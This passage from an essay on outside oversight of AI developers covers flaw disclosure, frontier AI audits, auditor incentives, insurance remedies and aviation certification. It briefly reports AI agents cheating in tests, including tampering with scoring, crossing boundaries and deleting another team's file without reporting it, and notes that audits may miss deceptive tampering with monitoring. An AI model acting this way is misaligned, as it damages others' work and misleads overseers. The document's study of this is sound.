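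The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But Amazon is unlikely to have kept pace. Even IBM, which improved the least of the three named companies, roughly halved its error rate for darker-skinned women. If Amazon had improved by the same proportion, its error rate in 2017 would have been about 64 per cent, worse than guessing at random. Kairos's would have been 46 per cent.

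Even if the named companies did improve faster, the audit may not have been the reason. There were only five companies, and the researchers did not assign them to the two groups at random. They added Amazon, for example, because police were using its technology. IBM also released its new version so soon after the audit that the company may already have been working on it. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. The publicity may also have put some pressure on companies the audit did not name, such as Kairos, which responded publicly to the original study. If so, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

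The follow-up does show that the companies could already have made a large repair within months. Microsoft was selling a program that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Six months after receiving the audit, it released one that misclassified about one in 65. Before the audit, Microsoft had either not measured the problem or not thought it worth fixing.

These repairs were also narrow. They seem to have relied mainly on more varied training photographs, and IBM built one collection from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their faces. A US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms, published in 2019, found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In 2020, during protests over racism, IBM left the facial recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft said they would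 temporarily stop selling the technology to police. Those decisions changed what the products were for, which making them more accurate could not have done.

### Deadlines for repairing software

Security researchers have decades of experience with companies that can repair their products but are slow to do it. They usually report a flaw to the company privately and publish the details after a deadline.

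The evidence that publicity speeds up repairs is weaker than one might expect. In 2010 Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that software companies release patches sooner when a flaw becomes public. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, re-analyses their data from 2001 to 2003 and shows that companies took longer to repair publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. This may be because people keep the most dangerous flaws private and companies repair those first.

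After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer to repair. But it seems to have read its result backwards. Its statistical model estimates how quickly patches appear. A positive figure for private reporting therefore means that those patches tended to come sooner, just as the positive figure for severity means that companies fixed dangerous flaws sooner. The model also fits the data poorly. The re-analysis therefore doesn't support the original conclusion, though it is too weak to overturn it.

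From 2019 to 2021, Project Zero told companies about 376 flaws and gave them 90 days to release a fix for each, plus 14 more if the fix was nearly ready. Schoen (2022) reports that companies fixed 351 of these flaws and declined to fix 14. They met the 90-day deadline for about 85 per cent of the repairs and used the extra 14 days for another 10 per cent. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021.

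There was no comparison group without a deadline, and Project Zero's researchers may have chosen different kinds of product in different years. Schoen also warns that companies may act faster on Project Zero's reports because they know it will publish and they trust its work. If so, the threat of publication works, but companies may be taking longer to act on other people's reports as a result.

Schoen's figures for web browsers also show that writing a repair can take less time than releasing it. Chrome's engineers took an average of 5 days to produce a public fix and another 25 to release it to users. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, the averages were 12 and 61 days.

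Project Zero has since made its disclosure policy stricter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish almost every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for late fixes or for users to install them. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. AI has made flaws easier for attackers to find, and Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Companies it consulted feared that a harsh deadline would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, or that firms unable to meet the deadline would stop trying.

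Thirty days may be enough to fix faulty code, but retraining a language model and checking it for new faults can take longer. Under a rigid deadline, developers could resort to a filter or a new system prompt when they need to change the training. Yet the main reason for keeping a flaw secret is that attackers could exploit it before the company fixes it. That reason applies to a jailbreak but hardly at all to flattery, and users who learn that a chatbot flatters them can start discounting its praise at once. A harm that users are already suffering is also more like a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, for which Project Zero has allowed companies seven days instead of 90.

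### Reporting flaws in AI systems

People who find flaws in AI systems have no equally established way to report them. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on four developers' models may have to fill in four different forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a system for sharing reports among all affected developers.

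*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordinating centre could share reports by labelling each one and letting organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. For example, Meta could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency every report with consequences for cybersecurity.

The legal protection, or "safe harbour", is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. To find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, a researcher may have to send messages that the developer's terms of service forbid. Without protection, the researcher could lose their account or face legal action. Researchers with no university or company to defend them are the most likely to be put off.

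By June 2026 developers had adopted parts of this scheme. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 questions. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the available channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

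For design-level harms, a more serious limitation is that these channels accept only certain kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues classify Anthropic's channel, Google's channel and one of OpenAI's two channels as being for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's other channel as for safety incidents. A teacher who suspects that an AI tutor's constant praise is holding back a whole class would have trouble fitting that concern into either category.

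Developers also need more information than most forms request. Most ask only for the model's name, but Claude, for example, comes in several versions, and people reach it through Anthropic's website or other companies' products. If the teacher's report does not say which product the class used, Anthropic's staff can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the model, which they would have to repair, or in a deployer's instructions.

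Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It accepts flaws of any kind, whether or not they have caused harm yet, and can send one report to several developers, coordinating bodies and public databases. The team consulted 49 experts, nine of them at AI developers, and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the design. The companies' involvement suggests that they see some value in outsiders' reports, but it doesn't oblige them to repair the flaws people report or to protect the people who report them.

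### Who should confirm that a repair worked

A developer has to test its own repair first, because it can compare the new version with the old one and look for new faults before users encounter them. But it shouldn't be the only judge of the result. After IBM updated its face classifier, it ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The independent follow-up found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99 per cent confidence, while the follow-up counted the answer for every face the program detected. IBM's figure could be accurate and still mislead a customer who needed an answer for every photograph.

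Even with ordinary software, people often disagree about whether a company has repaired a flaw. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero and the company often exchange several messages about a flaw before they agree, and she expects agreement to get harder as companies try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. Project Zero will still check fixes and tell companies when it thinks one has failed, but its judgment will no longer affect when it publishes.

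Whoever reported a harm can repeat the test that revealed it, but should add new questions in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones. Between the two face-classification audits, the researchers withheld their set of photographs from the companies, although the published study described the set well enough for a company to assemble a similar one.

Even an outside tester using essays the developer had never seen could confirm only that the flattering tutor now praises fewer bad essays. Teachers would be the first to know whether their pupils' writing had improved.

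## Whether outside auditors would do better

The developer of the flattering tutor could hire an outside auditor to look for the fault, explain it and check the repair. An ideal auditor would understand the model as well as the people who trained it, see everything they see, and have nothing to lose by writing a harsh report. If such auditors were available, premise 6, that no other arrangement does better than relying on developers, would be hard to defend. But real auditors are scarce, they usually see only part of what the developer's staff can see, and many depend on developers for their income.

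In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such auditing as third parties rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By frontier AI they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit if demand for audits grows. But they are frank about what auditors can't yet do, and they want audits to complement developers' internal safety work rather than replace it.

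### Finding people who can do the work

Outsiders find problems that developers miss. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Auditors who work with several companies can also check one company's model for faults they have seen in another's. A newcomer is also less likely to share the groupthink of a close team, whose members may keep their doubts to themselves.

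An audit requires expertise in model testing, information security, company management and sometimes a specialist field such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in subcontractors. To audit a companion chatbot, a firm would probably also need psychologists and someone who knows how to study users over several months.

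Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies. Many of these companies are not publicly traded, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors, but including them creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and suggest that its recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's supervision. Such rules give up some competence to gain independence, because the person most likely to guess why a model flatters people may have helped to train it last year.

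Governments could employ auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under government oversight, because they think most governments would struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the technology.

### What an auditor can conclude

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers of an audit how far they can rely on it:

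| Level | Typical time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions of a system, and a few internal records | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
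| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
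| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and a few assessments had reached it. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

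They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment and buildings, so the shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle for them than the price.

In the case of the GPT-4o update, an AAL-1 auditor could have put the same questions to the old and new versions and compared how much each flattered users, but only if the auditor had thought to test for flattery. OpenAI was also updating GPT-4o every few months, and an audit lasting several weeks might have delayed each release. An AAL-2 auditor could have interviewed the testers who felt that something was off and read the record of the decision to launch. Only an AAL-3 auditor would have had routine access to staff discussions on Slack, since that level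 includes internal messages about safety.

An accurate audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the system prompt, relaxes a filter or switches on a feature such as memory. Or it may cover only the company's best-known product while a riskier version is in use elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold.

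An audit can reach a high assurance level while applying a poor standard. For example, an auditor could establish beyond doubt that a companion chatbot keeps people talking for as long as its makers intended. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover, but they acknowledge that there are no agreed, detailed criteria yet for judging frontier systems. They also leave out companies that only build products on other companies' models. An audit of the model behind the AI tutor could therefore miss the tutoring company's decision to judge its service by how many minutes pupils spend on it.

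### When the company chooses its auditor

In most industries, the company under examination chooses and pays its auditor. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions of dollars in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

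AI developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that this gives developers substantial influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. A fixed fee helps, but an auditor may still fear losing future work or access if its report is critical. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Those limits would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers, since an auditor with six equal clients would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each.

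Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit firm expects to make $1 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and that an honest, critical report would increase the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. That report has an expected cost of $400,000. A lenient report costs the firm money only if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, and exposure would cost the firm $10 million in future profits from all its clients, the lenient report has an expected cost of $200,000, which makes it the better business decision.

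A regulator could change this by checking more of the audit firm's work. If the chance of exposure rose to 10 per cent, leniency would cost the firm $1 million on average. Or someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. A critical report would then no longer put the firm's future work at risk, so even a 2 per cent chance of exposure would give it a financial reason to be honest. The firm might still skip tests to save money, though, or take a bribe.

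### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this scheme, in which each plant hired and paid a private auditor who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. As safeguards, the state required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

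Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plant owners agreed the audits were unreliable. People in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

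- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
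- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

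Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5 in every 100, a drop of roughly 80 per cent. Some auditors still cheated, since suspiciously many of their readings still fell just below the limit for particles. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

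Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

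Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but its timing was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have started to collude.

### How far the result carries over to AI

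Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But they think auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind, and said that in all the ones they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Their most useful finding for AI is that the same audit firms became more truthful when the rules changed. A developer's choice of a reputable auditor is therefore not much reassurance if that auditor depends on the developer for work.

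Back-checks would be much harder to do well. Two technicians who sample the same pipe should get similar pollution readings, but two teams testing a chatbot for flattery might write different questions and disagree about which answers count as flattery. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time, and a back-checker could contradict an honest auditor just as often. A bonus for matching the back-checker might reward luck or encourage auditors to guess the other team's findings.

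The amount of cheating an auditor finds in AI agents depends on how the auditor defines it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks the rules. An auditor with a narrower definition could honestly report a lower figure. UK AISI uses another AI model to detect cheating, and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

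AI auditors are also less likely than Gujarat's to invent figures, because a lenient auditor can more easily choose undemanding tests and report the results accurately. A back-checker who repeated those tests would get the same results. To expose the leniency, back-checkers would have to choose their own tests, which would make it harder to tell whether the auditor was lenient or the two teams had measured different things.

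Random assignment might also work less well for AI companies than it did in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and measuring pollution is much the same from one textile plant to the next. An auditor new to an AI company may need months to learn how the company trains and releases its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client.

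Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters. An auditor's honest report that a chatbot is making people dependent on it may change very little if no law or customer gives the developer a reason to act.

### Licences, insurance or assignment

The most popular remedy in the United States is for governments to license the auditors. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) traces this idea to a paper that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield released in December 2019. In their scheme, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield presents the scheme as part of a broader argument that the law should create institutions that can make and apply rules for AI, as well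 as the rules themselves.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a version of the scheme, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that they are needed because governments can't keep up with AI and companies can't be trusted to "grade [their] own homework". Fortune (2026) published a similar argument, using the example of Boeing, which does not get to decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because US regulators had certified the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

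Legislators have begun to take up outside auditing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that creates a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department can approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a developer somewhat in court but not protect it completely.

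In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Weil objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier under these laws. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks shopped for the credit-rating agency that would approve their securities. Verifiers would likewise compete to be lenient. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil argues that a government able to judge their technical work would need them much less.

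That last argument is too strong. In Gujarat, the back-checkers were certified auditors from a different part of the system, so the regulator did not have to take the samples. A government could likewise pay one licensed verifier to repeat a sample of another's work. The government would still need to know enough to judge disagreements between the two, but that is easier than auditing every model.

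Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance. The government would set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. An insurer would study the developer's models itself or hire specialists before setting a premium. It could require repairs as a condition of cover, monitor the developer during the year, and reassess it after a major change such as a large new training run. If the insurer underestimated the danger, it would have to pay the claims. Weil's precedents include Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, and the US car insurers who fund independent safety ratings.

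This would help most when a developer could not otherwise pay for the harm it does. In the earlier example of the $25 million repair, a company that could not pay for all the harm had no financial reason to make the repair unless its chance of having to pay was above 62.5 per cent. If it had to insure the full amount, and the premium accurately reflected the risk, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

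Insurance does much less to reduce harm that nobody can prove. If the chance of having to pay is only 10 per cent, even a perfectly accurate premium would not make that repair worthwhile. An insurer that covers a developer's court losses also has little reason to want a study that would help injured users. In a post published by the Institute for Law and AI, a writer who works for an AI insurance company asks whether insurers will reduce harm or "merely shield their policyholders from liability". The second outcome seems quite likely for a chatbot that gradually isolates people from their friends.

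Insurers may also not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude it. The paper recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on the frequency and size of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. But he accepts that no insurer could pay for the most extreme catastrophes, and would keep public oversight for those. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bonds as another source of money. A developer would make regular payments to investors, who would lose their capital if a defined catastrophe occurred. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* uses insurance as an example of how private governance depends on government.

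In the arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment, a public body would assign auditors and pay them from a common pool. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement run by an independent non-profit. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, to a fund that would choose the assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly, but companies that can stop contributing may still have some influence over whom it hires. A public body could make payment compulsory.

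The main differences between the remedies are as follows:

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a lenient auditor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Its licence and reputation |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer, which does the assessment or hires someone | The developer, through its premium | The cost of successful claims |
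| Pooled fund run by a non-profit | The fund | Developers jointly | Future work from the fund |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body, perhaps at random | Developers jointly, if the law requires it | Future work, and some pay if back-checks affect it |

Assignment has the best evidence behind it and removes the conflict most directly. It could be combined with licensing or insurance. For example, a public body could assign only licensed verifiers, or require insurers to use assessors it had assigned. None of these remedies would increase the number of people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company and say researchers urgently need to study them.

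### The White House accord

For now, American developers are choosing their own auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a White House accord, released on 29 September 2026, promising to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

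These commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for completing the audits. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards for the controls to be audited.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls in question, while another hired a firm with no ties to it and let that firm examine whatever it chose, and both would have kept their promise. An auditor could also agree to examine so little that a favourable report misled customers. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It requires less in the way of auditors'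 qualifications than Gujarat's old system, which at least required them to get a certificate.

The accord gives auditors a way into companies that might otherwise have refused them. It also gives the companies a reason to pay for more auditors, which could ease the shortage. But the companies pay their auditors in the same way as the Gujarat plants that did not get the new system.

### The same test for every company

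Outsiders can also test many companies' models in the same way, without waiting for anyone to hire them. OpenAI's figure for how often o3 makes things up is little help to someone choosing between o3 and a competitor's model unless both were asked the same questions. Developers sometimes test rivals' models alongside their own, but a developer that writes the questions can train its own model on them, and its rivals have good reason to distrust the results.

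Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, is an attempt at such a comparison. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The tracker has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios, each with one or more variants, and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

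OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini 4 Neon, also made by Google, cheated in 8 per cent of runs, so a customer can't safely judge a model by its maker.

Small differences in score may not mean much, because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. One such scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for a score of 62.8 per cent. Developers with high scores, and their customers, now know that some competitors have largely avoided the problem. *Gender Shades* brought similar publicity to the companies it named, and they later made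 large improvements.

The tracker has weaknesses as an audit. Its questions are private, so nobody outside Gray Swan can repeat the tests unless the company shares them, and its results need checking as much as any auditor's. Readers would also want to know whether Gray Swan sells services to any of the companies it ranks, a kind of relationship Desai thinks assessors should disclose. Only 20 models have a score for cheating, and that score counts runs regardless of how much damage the agent did. The score also doesn't show why a model cheats, and finding that out would usually require the developer's training records.

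InternetUA reports that Gray Swan also tests for dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. These are closer to the harm a companion chatbot might do. A test can measure how often a chatbot urges people to stay when they try to say goodbye, but Gray Swan would have to follow the chatbot's users to find out whether they see less of their friends six months later.

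## Arrangements that use the developer's knowledge but not its verdict

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new airliner before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. Manufacturers understand their aircraft much better than FAA inspectors do, so the agency lets some of a manufacturer's own employees review designs and approve documents on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Delegation is meant to let the regulator use the manufacturer's knowledge, but with the Boeing 737 MAX it also let Boeing decide much of what the FAA was supposed to decide.

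### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines that Boeing mounted higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to raise the nose further. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s so that pilots of those planes could switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training proved necessary.

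The first version of MCAS acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle and under unusually strong g-forces, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar handling problem at lower speeds, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on one sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor falsely showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a switch, but five seconds later it would push again.

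MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, responded to a false reading on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software had done what Boeing designed it to do, so the remedy had to be a different design.

Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. Investigators for a US House committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, and that none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of these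 representatives said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and some of its staff knew about the 2016 change. But Boeing had spread the information across many documents and did not keep them all up to date. The FAA group that decides what training pilots need thought MCAS activated only in rare, high-speed conditions. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked this group to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. According to prosecutors, he discovered in a simulator that November that MCAS also activated at low speed, and did not tell the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the next year. If he did learn of the change only in November, then the person responsible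 for explaining the aircraft to the FAA had not known about the change for months after Boeing made it.

Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more. At first it left Boeing to approve 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary found that the FAA had followed its certification process, and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it.

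Better information might not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody changed it. The agency had the power to ground the fleet. Instead, it reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and wrongly let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and managers who pressure those employees can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle.

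The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again on alternate weeks. This seems a reasonable place to start, because the certificate mostly concerns whether an aircraft matches its approved design. An employee can check that without having to tell the company that the design is wrong.

### Crash investigators who need the manufacturer

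The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), another US agency, relies on manufacturers just as heavily but gives them much less say in its conclusions. It has about 400 staff and investigates accidents involving many kinds of aircraft, trains, ships and road vehicles, so it can't employ a specialist in every engine and valve. It gets technical help from organisations it names as "parties", such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union.

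Parties send engineers and other specialists to join working groups, each led by one of the board's staff. They help examine the wreckage, decode recordings, run tests and agree on a factual record. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The staff then analyse the facts without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. Each party may submit its own conclusions, which the board publishes, and may ask the board to reconsider its decision.

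The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows why it is useful to draw on a developer's knowledge but leave the verdict to others. The plane, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. Investigators suspected that the rudder had swung to one side but did not know whether the pilots or a fault had moved it. In 1996 they chilled a rudder valve and injected hot fluid to see whether it would jam. A Boeing engineer who studied the results realised that a jammed valve could turn the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilot wanted. Boeing still argued that the evidence did not show this had happened on Flight 427, and that the crew might have pressed the wrong pedal. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed, and three years later the FAA ordered a redesigned rudder system for every 737.

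Boeing's expertise therefore supplied a crucial part of the explanation, but the company's opinion of the accident did not settle the outcome. Without Boeing's help, the board might never have worked out how the valve failed. But the investigation took more than four years, and airlines kept flying 737s during that time, although the FAA ordered some changes before it ended.

The best-known criticism comes from a review that the board commissioned from the research institute RAND. *Safety in the Skies* (1999) pointed out that the parties most able to help are often the ones that victims' families will sue. A manufacturer may then use its place in the investigation to prepare its defence, or steer investigators towards a cause that is somebody else's fault. The report judged that this made the party system potentially unreliable in complex accidents with a lot of money at stake. It also found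 that the board's staff were overworked and needed better training. It recommended that the board draw more on experts from universities, government laboratories and other organisations with no stake in the result, but did not recommend abolishing the party system.

The board defends the system by saying that its own staff lead the groups and write the analysis, and that parties with opposing interests watch one another. If a manufacturer tries to hide a faulty valve, an airline or a pilots' union has good reason to object. The board kept the system, and in 2003 it opened a training academy.

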